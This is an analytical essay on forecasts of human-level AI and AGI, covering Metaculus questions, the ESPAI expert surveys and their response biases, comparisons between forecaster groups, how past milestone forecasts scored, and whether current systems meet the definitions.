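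The harder question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two experts. Neither question requires AI to do any actual job, so a system could meet either standard and still fall far short of HLMI and of AGI as LEAP defines it.

The Turing test may be the main obstacle to weakly general AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. The test is also awkward to apply now that the competition has ended. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

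The median dates on Metaculus have moved back and forth:

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | not available |
| February 2025 | not available | April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | not available |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Later in 2026 (approximate) | September 2027 | November 2030 |

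The last row seems to be the newest, though its exact date is uncertain. In those figures, the middle half of Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, forecasts based on such capability tests, including those on Metaculus, shortened from about 50 years to about five. But from December 2024 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI kept moving later, so it stayed about two years away.

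A constant two-year wait can be consistent. A forecaster who thinks that an event has a 29% chance of happening in each year, however long it has already taken, will always give a median of two years, because

1 − 0.71² ≈ 50%

But AI improved a great deal in that period, which should have raised the yearly chance. Perhaps forecasters were increasingly predicting when someone would run all four tests on one system, rather than when a system could pass them. One of the tests is playing a video game from 1984, and few companies have much reason to prove that their latest model can do that.

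Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market where people bet play money, copies the harder Metaculus question. It has shown an expected year of about 2036. This is an average, and the possibility of a very late arrival makes it later, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with an earlier median on Metaculus.

Even on one website, medians from separate questions may be inconsistent. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, and another Metaculus question gave a median of 32.8 months from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. Adding the two gives July 2030, nearly three years before the June 2033 median for the first general AI system. It would be odd for superintelligence to come first, unless it still couldn't assemble a model car, which the general AI question requires.

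This is partly because only 332 people had forecast the gap, while about 1,800 had forecast general AI. Adding medians can also give too early a date when some outcomes are very late. The forecast for the gap had a long tail, with its middle half running from 9 to 135 months.

Metaculus's dates are also closer to unconditional than LEAP's 2050. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199 or never, while LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that their panel wouldn't recognise AGI before 2100. It is therefore fairer to compare Metaculus's 2030 with LEAP's 2058, which makes the gap 28 years instead of 20. Someone could consistently hold both forecasts by expecting AI to pass Metaculus's four tests decades before it can outperform excellent professionals in every desk job.

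## How much depends on who is asked?

Among AI researchers, the biggest known difference is regional. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, all respondents read the same definition of HLMI. Those with a first degree from Asia collectively gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while the figure for those with one from North America was 74 years. Seniority, citations and place of publication seem to matter much less. It is harder to tell how much the researchers who reply differ from those who don't. About 90% of those invited to the 2024 round did not reply.

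### Where researchers took their first degree

Grace and colleagues used the location of each respondent's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from, because many of the Asian respondents had moved to other continents to study or work. The two countries with the most respondents also differed widely, with median forecasts of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

The gap between Asian and North American respondents remains in a regression that holds gender, citations, seniority and question format constant, so it isn't explained by the Asian group being younger or seeing a different format. The coefficient for North America compared with Asia was 1.05, about three times the 0.34 for format. Grace and colleagues rescaled their inputs, but region and format are both yes-or-no variables that rescaling would change by similar amounts, so the ratio should roughly hold.

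The Asian group also gave earlier dates than the North American group for all four jobs in the survey, but the gap ranged from about five months for truck driver to almost 15 years for AI researcher. Grace and colleagues don't explain the regional gap.

The gap was still there in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other researchers combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 isn't directly comparable, because it was between the Asian and North American groups, while the 2023 comparison also includes Europeans, whose forecasts had fallen between those two. The gap has probably narrowed, but by less than the difference between 44 and 11 years.

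A regional gap this large could create a false trend if the mix of respondents changed. Researchers educated in Asia were about 33% of the respondents with a known region in 2016 and 39% in 2023. A six-point shift toward a group that expects HLMI 11 to 44 years sooner would bring the combined date forward by one to three years. But the date moved 14 years between those rounds, so most of the change must have another cause.

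### Seniority, citations and venue

In the 2016 regression, neither seniority (*p* = 0.47) nor citations (*p* = 0.45) predicted the date a person gave. The 2023 results also showed no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but this is weak evidence that no effect exists. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by citation count, and each quarter had only 53 to 63 people. By the formula used earlier for comparing definitions, comparing the top and bottom quarters would reliably detect a difference only if one group's wait was about 2.4 times as long as the other's.

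Publication venue matters very little. In 2023, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave an HLMI date within about three months of the date given by people who had published only at the four newer venues. For the automation of all occupations, the difference was six years, which is small compared with a wait of 93 years.

### The people who don't reply

The response rate has fallen with each round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. The last figure comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The fall since 2023 may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the 15% leaves out email addresses that didn't work. Counting those would make it 14%.

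A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey wrong. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited reply, and they give HLMI an average probability *R* of arriving by some year. If the others would have given an average of *N*, the published figure is too high by

(1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

If *R* is 50% and *N* is 40%, the published figure is about eight percentage points too high with a response rate of 21%, and nine points too high with a response rate of 10%. The fall in the response rate adds only about one point to the error. The error depends far more on how the people who reply differ from those who don't, which we can't observe directly.

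For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues compared the public profiles of 406 respondents with those of a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied. The regional mix was similar, but the non-respondents had on average 65% more citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for respondents. Both differences were statistically significant. Grace and colleagues describe them as small, which seems to understate them, but the differences would distort the forecast only if senior and highly cited people give different dates from other researchers.

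The 2023 comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

Researchers educated in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, according to AI Impacts. They made up 39% of the people who answered about HLMI, but would have made up about 46% if response rates had been equal. Correcting for this would move the combined date earlier by less than a year. Critics mostly worry about a bias towards alarm, which would instead make the published date too early.

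Comparing the profiles of respondents and non-respondents can't detect differences of opinion that don't show up in a career history. Two researchers may have the same background, job and number of citations, but one finds predictions about HLMI fascinating and answers the survey, while the other thinks they are silly and deletes the email. If researchers who find these predictions fascinating also expect HLMI sooner, the survey's date will be too early even when the two groups match on every measured characteristic.

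### The organisers' reply to critics

In October 2025, Katja Grace answered the main objections to ESPAI in an FAQ for AI Impacts. As she describes them, critics say the response rate is low, people worried about AI are more likely to take part, and others quit when they reach questions about human extinction.

Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She also mentions a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a rate of 4%. By these comparisons, ESPAI's response rate is fairly good for a survey of its size, but that doesn't show whether its respondents are typical.

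Grace's first argument against a large bias is that the invitation didn't mention risk. It did include links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out what the survey was about. In 2022, she tried different combinations of affiliations and logos, and they made no consistent difference to how many people replied, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

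About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey answered no questions, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished it. Bias from people quitting partway is harder to rule out for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

Grace also argues that AI safety researchers are too few to affect the results much. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who are safety researchers. But including those who had thought "a lot" brings the total to 1,113 people, or 40% of respondents, and many of them may have had firm opinions before they were invited to take the survey.

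Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5%, which is a good answer to the claim that worried researchers produced that figure. The FAQ doesn't break down the HLMI dates this way, though anyone could do so with the anonymised answers.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". If many respondents had held unusual views, they would probably have reported more disagreement, unless they didn't realise their views were unusual.

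Some people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and two of the 12 who used it objected to the likely consequences of such research. One worried that it would help the case for slowing AI down, and the other that it would draw attention away from present-day problems. Grace suggests that possibly 10% of non-respondents decline because of their views, but she thinks that figure is probably too high and that the effect would be small anyway.

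The effect on the dates might not be so small. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose this group would have given HLMI only a 10% chance by 2047, while everyone else averaged 50%. Including the group would lower the average to about 47%. The published curve rises by nearly two points a year before 2047 and by about half a point a year afterwards, so the year it reaches 50% would move between two and seven years later. This is close to a worst case for this kind of refusal, but it shows that a small group with strong views can matter.

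### Researchers who never get an invitation

ESPAI also misses people who don't publish at the venues it samples. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round thinks it probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

This problem is separate from the low response rate among industry researchers in 2023, who did receive invitations. Someone who works on an unreleased model and publishes nothing is neither a respondent nor a non-respondent, so comparing the two groups can't reveal that such people are missing.

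Staff at frontier companies might well give earlier dates, since they see new systems before anyone else, and people who expect HLMI soon may be keener to work there. In 2023, working in industry had no significant association with the date respondents gave for HLMI. But that result covers only industry researchers who publish, many of whom don't work on frontier models.

### Five groups with the same questionnaire

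The best recent comparison between professions is Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public the same questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours.

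Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, much like those in LEAP. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to HLMI but short of "every task". AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

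On average, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, economists 14.0% and the public 18.1%. These averages span only 5.5 percentage points, while the middle half of the answers within each group spans a much wider range. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company staff and policy researchers into one group of AI experts.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
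| Economists | 69 | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 52 | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

Economists' and AI experts' forecasts of AI progress by 2030 span almost identical ranges, even though economists are often thought of as the sceptics. The two groups differ more about how progress would affect economic growth. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%.

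There are reasons to be careful with this result. Only 27 of the AI experts work at AI companies, and grouping them with 25 policy researchers could hide a difference between the two groups. Selection may also be a bigger problem here than in ESPAI, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of the economists they had contacted. This changed the results little, but the other groups were too small to weight.

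The wording may also have made the groups' answers more similar. As in LEAP, respondents had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so some may have given an expected share of votes instead of a probability. With the figures from titotal's example, two people who did this and whose beliefs differ by 10 points would give answers only 6.5 points apart.

### Respondents compared with wording

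Karger and colleagues asked about probabilities for 2030, so their results can't be converted into a difference in years. LEAP's AGI question has dates for two kinds of forecaster, while the other rows come from ESPAI. The two regional waits for 2023 are rough estimates based on the 11-year gap and the overall 24-year wait.

| What differs | Waits for a 50% chance, in years | Longer wait divided by shorter |
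|---|---|---|
| All tasks or all occupations, 2023 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| First degree in Asia or North America, 2016 | 30 and 74 | 2.5 |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years, 2023 | 17 and 34 | 2.0 |
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere, 2023 | about 17 and 28 | 1.6 |
| Superforecasters or experts, LEAP, 2026 | 21 and 24 | 1.1 |

In the 2023 round, the question's wording changed the forecast date more than the respondents' region did. Forecasts differ least between types of expert, while the public has often given dates decades earlier than researchers have.

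The rows for wording also measure cause and effect more reliably, because ESPAI assigned its question versions at random. Nobody can randomly assign people a country or a profession, and researchers educated in Asia and North America may differ in many ways that the survey didn't measure, including how likely they were to reply.

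## How accurate have the forecasts been, and would an arrival be recognised?

Nobody can score most HLMI forecasts yet, because their dates are still in the future. The few dates that have passed provide little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are. About a third of the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 gave an estimate of 20 years, and they were wrong. In 2016 the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, so the forecast could still have been good.

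The same researchers also gave dates for narrower milestones, and many of those dates have passed. By one count, they were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach by early 2023. They were much worse at predicting which ones, and their date for contest mathematics was about 25 years too late.

### The 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey asked when 32 milestones would become feasible for AI. Zhang and colleagues later checked how many of them AI had reached by 1 January 2022. They also simulated the number expected by that date, using the probability that the combined 2016 forecast gave each milestone. The simulated average was 3.92 milestones, with a 95% range from one to seven.

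AI had reached two milestones. In July 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top poker players, and in March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari video games. Two is inside the range, so the shortfall could easily be chance. The real range is probably wider, because a single advance can bring several milestones at once, while the simulation draws each one separately. For the 2019 survey, the same method gave an average of 1.65 milestones, and AI reached one.

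Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones about a year later and found a much closer match. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine by February 2023, and he judged that it had reached ten.

The two checks also disagree about which milestones had been reached. Zhang and colleagues' tables cover 20 of the 32 milestones, and Levermore counted five of those 20 as reached. Both checks counted only poker. Levermore's extra year can explain why he added milestones such as transcribing speech, but not why he left out Atari, which Zhang and colleagues had already counted. Levermore says his judgements are somewhat subjective, and his 90% confidence interval for the number reached is 7 to 15.

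He also used only the answers from people who had named years for set probabilities, a format that tends to produce earlier dates. Combining both formats would probably have put the researchers' expectation below nine milestones, and reaching ten would mean that AI had progressed faster than they thought.

To score the forecasts, Levermore calculated a Brier score, which is the average over all milestones of

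(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the researchers gave and *o* is 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. If all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, they would have got 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and if the dates had been one and a half times closer, 0.29.

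Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. The researchers were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but showed little skill in predicting which ones. This is partly because Levermore's method treats any probability between 10% and 50% as 10%, so a finer method might have revealed more skill.

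Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

### Feasible or achieved?

If a laboratory reaches a milestone before the date it was forecast to become feasible, the public record can show that the forecast was too late. The record can hardly ever show that such a forecast was too early, because a milestone may have been feasible even if no laboratory has reached it.

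| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 forecast | Has AI shown that it's feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Probably |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Probably |
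| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not due yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Yes, by November 2025 |

The researchers expected machines to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The model hadn't sat the contest alongside the students, but that doesn't matter because the forecast was about feasibility. In 2019 a new group of researchers had given median answers that implied a year between 2029 and 2032, which was much sooner than the earlier forecast but still later than DeepSeek's reported result.

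The standard for translation was fairly low. A machine only had to translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. Current language models can very probably do this, but Levermore didn't count the milestone as met in February 2023. Zhang and colleagues had noted in 2022 that several language milestones might already be feasible without anyone having tested the latest models on them.

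The essay milestone shows how the meaning of a definition can change. The essay had to earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 a plagiarism detector was software that looked for copied passages, and a language model's original text will usually pass that test. Schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If this counts as a plagiarism detector, the milestone is harder to reach than it was when the researchers made their forecasts.

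Levermore left GPT-4's abilities out of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the version of his analysis on the forum LessWrong, because he counted only what companies had made public. OpenAI seemed to have finished the model by February 2023 but hadn't released it. If he had counted what was feasible, which is what the 2016 question asked about, he might have found that more than ten milestones had been met.

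By contrast, neither of the two milestones for robots, folding laundry and driving trucks, has clearly been met. Several companies have since filmed robots folding laundry, but the films don't show that a robot can keep up with a shop employee on any pile of clothes. Aurora began driverless truck deliveries on a Texas highway in 2025, but that is only part of a truck driver's job, and the forecast was for machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

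Even for a milestone with a clear result, the size of the error depends on how the forecast is calculated from the survey responses. Grace and colleagues' method gives 2025 as the year by which the researchers surveyed in 2016 saw a 50% chance of reaching the Atari milestone, about five years after Agent57 reached it. Zhang and colleagues' method gives late 2033 from the same survey, more than 13 years after Agent57.

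### The AI 2025 survey

A more recent survey asked for forecasts only a year ahead, so they can already be checked against what happened. The website AI Digest ran it with the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

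Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, but the survey's organisers and analysts describe it differently. According to Epoch AI, HLMI meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, "seemingly including robotics". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI puts its version in quotation marks, so participants probably saw that one. A participant who expected robotics to lag behind could have given dates many years apart for the two definitions.

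The participants forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Latest value when the survey was open | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
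| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right. They were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but AI scored 20 points above the median forecast on Cybench. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a best score of 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the forecast.

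The forecast for revenue was much too low, partly because the survey had given participants an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many participants also expected revenue only to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. One question was about persuasion, a category OpenAI dropped in April 2025, so that question never got an answer. The measure disappeared within four months, and a forecast about HLMI in 2060 needs one that will last much longer.

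### Does being right about benchmarks support an early date?

The AI Futures Project writes that, since the participants were about right on benchmarks, we would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030. But participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

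Bayes' rule shows why this matters. When new results come in, the odds of HLMI by 2030 change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(results | HLMI by 2030) / P(results | HLMI later)

If both groups predicted the results about equally well, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The results of 2025 were roughly what both groups expected.

People can agree about benchmarks and still give HLMI dates that are decades apart. Epoch AI uses the example of Eli Lifland, who said in an online discussion that he expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think can be learned about progress towards AGI from benchmark scores, and having more scores wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

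The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its panel gave a much later date for AGI than AI Digest's participants gave for HLMI, so the group with the earlier date also made the better benchmark forecasts. This is weak evidence for earlier dates, because people who subscribe to a newsletter about AI trends probably know the latest scores better than an economist on an expert panel does, regardless of their long-range views.

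In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between a person's HLMI date and the dates that person gave for three milestones (*p* = 0.695 and 0.785 in two versions of the test). If researchers' forecasts of the two are unrelated, a milestone that arrives earlier or later than they expected gives us little reason to correct their HLMI dates. But three answers per person are a rough measure of optimism, so the test could have missed a modest link. The test also compared dates rather than accuracy, and a careful forecaster might be accurate on both kinds of question while giving early dates for some milestones and a late one for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues plan to test this as more milestones come due. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long range.

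Some milestones should affect the HLMI date more than others. The Putnam result came decades earlier than forecast, but under the every-task definition it brings HLMI closer only if the same methods also help with the slowest tasks. Folding laundry and assembling LEGO may be better guides, and if anything, the researchers' forecasts for those tasks look too early.

### Do present systems meet the definitions?

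No system in late 2026 meets either the median-human or the every-task definition. The best evidence on how close current systems are comes from Mertens and colleagues, who had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The workers rated the output from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view it. A 7 meant it was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's output, and a 9 meant it was better than that.

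Across the 41 models in the study, 60% of the output scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The definitions require machines to do better than people, so only the 27% that scored 9 counts. Many of the models were old or small, though, and none was newer than the third quarter of 2025, so today's best models would surely do better.

We can estimate how much better from the trend, though only for output that scores at least 7. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, it was just under 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months later it should be

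30% × 2^(−1.25/2.5) ≈ 21%

so the best models would now succeed nearly 80% of the time. For work that is better than an average worker's, Mertens and colleagues project a success rate of 78% to 91% by 2030. They describe their projections as an upper bound, because progress may slow down.

Even a 91% success rate wouldn't show that AI had met the 2019 definition's threshold of over 90% of tasks, because a success rate counts attempts rather than tasks. One model might produce superior work on 91% of its attempts at every task, while another might always do so on 91% of tasks and never on the rest. They would have the same success rate but do very differently under the 2019 definition.

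Because the study left out physical work, its results by type of work can mislead. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The 69% covers only the written part of a repairer's job, such as drafting a report, so it doesn't mean AI is closer to replacing electricians than lawyers. O\*NET includes roofing, cleaning, cooking and nursing, so physical tasks almost certainly make up more than a tenth of it. If so, machines that could do only text-based work could not meet the 2019 definition, however well they did that work.

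If "the median human" in GovAI's definition means the median adult, the last obstacles to HLMI are tasks that almost anyone can do, rather than expert jobs. Language models have probably passed that standard for most specialised writing. But robots still can't reliably do physical work that most adults can, such as cleaning a bathroom, carrying a sofa upstairs or helping an old man out of bed in an ordinary home.

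In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to need between 80 and 124 years to be able to do the researchers' own job, depending on their region. Evidence of how much of that job machines can do now comes mostly from AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

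People still choose the research directions and make the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic also reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. The job of AI researcher therefore does not yet seem fully automatable, but machines have taken over much more of it in ten years than a forecast of 80 years or more would suggest. None of these figures compares the quality or cost of Claude's work with a person's, which the definition of FAOL requires.

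It is easy to show that machines don't yet meet the every-task definition, because one task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough, and there are plenty. Confirming that machines had met it would be much harder. Suppose that machines could do every task, but raters judged 1% of the tasks wrongly. In a test of 6,648 tasks, the number in the study by Mertens and colleagues, the raters would report about 66 failures. Nobody could tell from the results whether these were rating mistakes or tasks that machines still couldn't do.

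### Some researchers think it has already happened

In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll's definition, as Playtech reports it, requires only that a system match a well-trained person on "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, which could mean half of them or nearly all.

Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the findings of Mertens and colleagues meet this definition. In their study, about half of the output was at least as good as an average worker's. One researcher might call that a wide range of tasks at a professional level, while another might say a system that falls short half the time is nowhere near that level.

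The poll isn't good evidence that AGI exists. It recorded opinions without requiring respondents to test a system or name one that qualified, and 52.4% of them said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the belief that AGI already exists as a sign of persistent disagreement about what the term means and how far the technology has come.

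But the poll is good evidence about whether people would recognise an arrival. These researchers all work in the field, and within the same nine days some said the event had happened while most said it hadn't. HLMI may arrive the same way, with a growing share of people saying it is here and no day on which everyone agrees. Unlike LEAP and Metaculus, the academic surveys of HLMI have no rule for settling such arguments.

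### How could anyone score the public's 54%?

The median American in GovAI's 2018 survey gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing within ten years, so the deadline is June 2028. To score the forecast, someone would have to settle several things that the definition leaves open:

- A list of tasks. The definition covers tasks that were economically relevant in 2018, so O\*NET's list from that year would be a natural choice, without the tasks that law or custom reserves for people.
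- A number for "almost all". Zhang and colleagues chose 90% for their own survey a year later, but 99% would fit the words just as well.
- The people to compare machines with, either the median adult or the median paid worker.
- A test of physical tasks, with real robots in real kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

Nobody would need to test every task. If machines can do a share *p* of all tasks, a random sample of *n* tasks gives that share to within a margin of *m*, with 95% confidence, when

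*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* at 90% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is about 860. Mertens and colleagues covered far more tasks than that, but they could send text to raters online. For a physical task, the testers would need a robot, a place to work and several people to compete against it. They would also have to agree on all four points before seeing the results, because afterwards each side could choose the reading that made it right.

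Once the question is resolved, the 54% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.21 if HLMI has arrived and 0.29 if it hasn't. Both are close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get in either case, so the score will be only weak evidence of whether the median was a good forecast.

The individual answers can also be scored, and they differ much more. If we use the numbers that Zhang and Dafoe assigned to each range of answers and leave out people who said "I don't know", respondents will score about 0.28 on average if HLMI has arrived by June 2028 and 0.37 if it hasn't. In either case, an answer of 50% would score better than the average.
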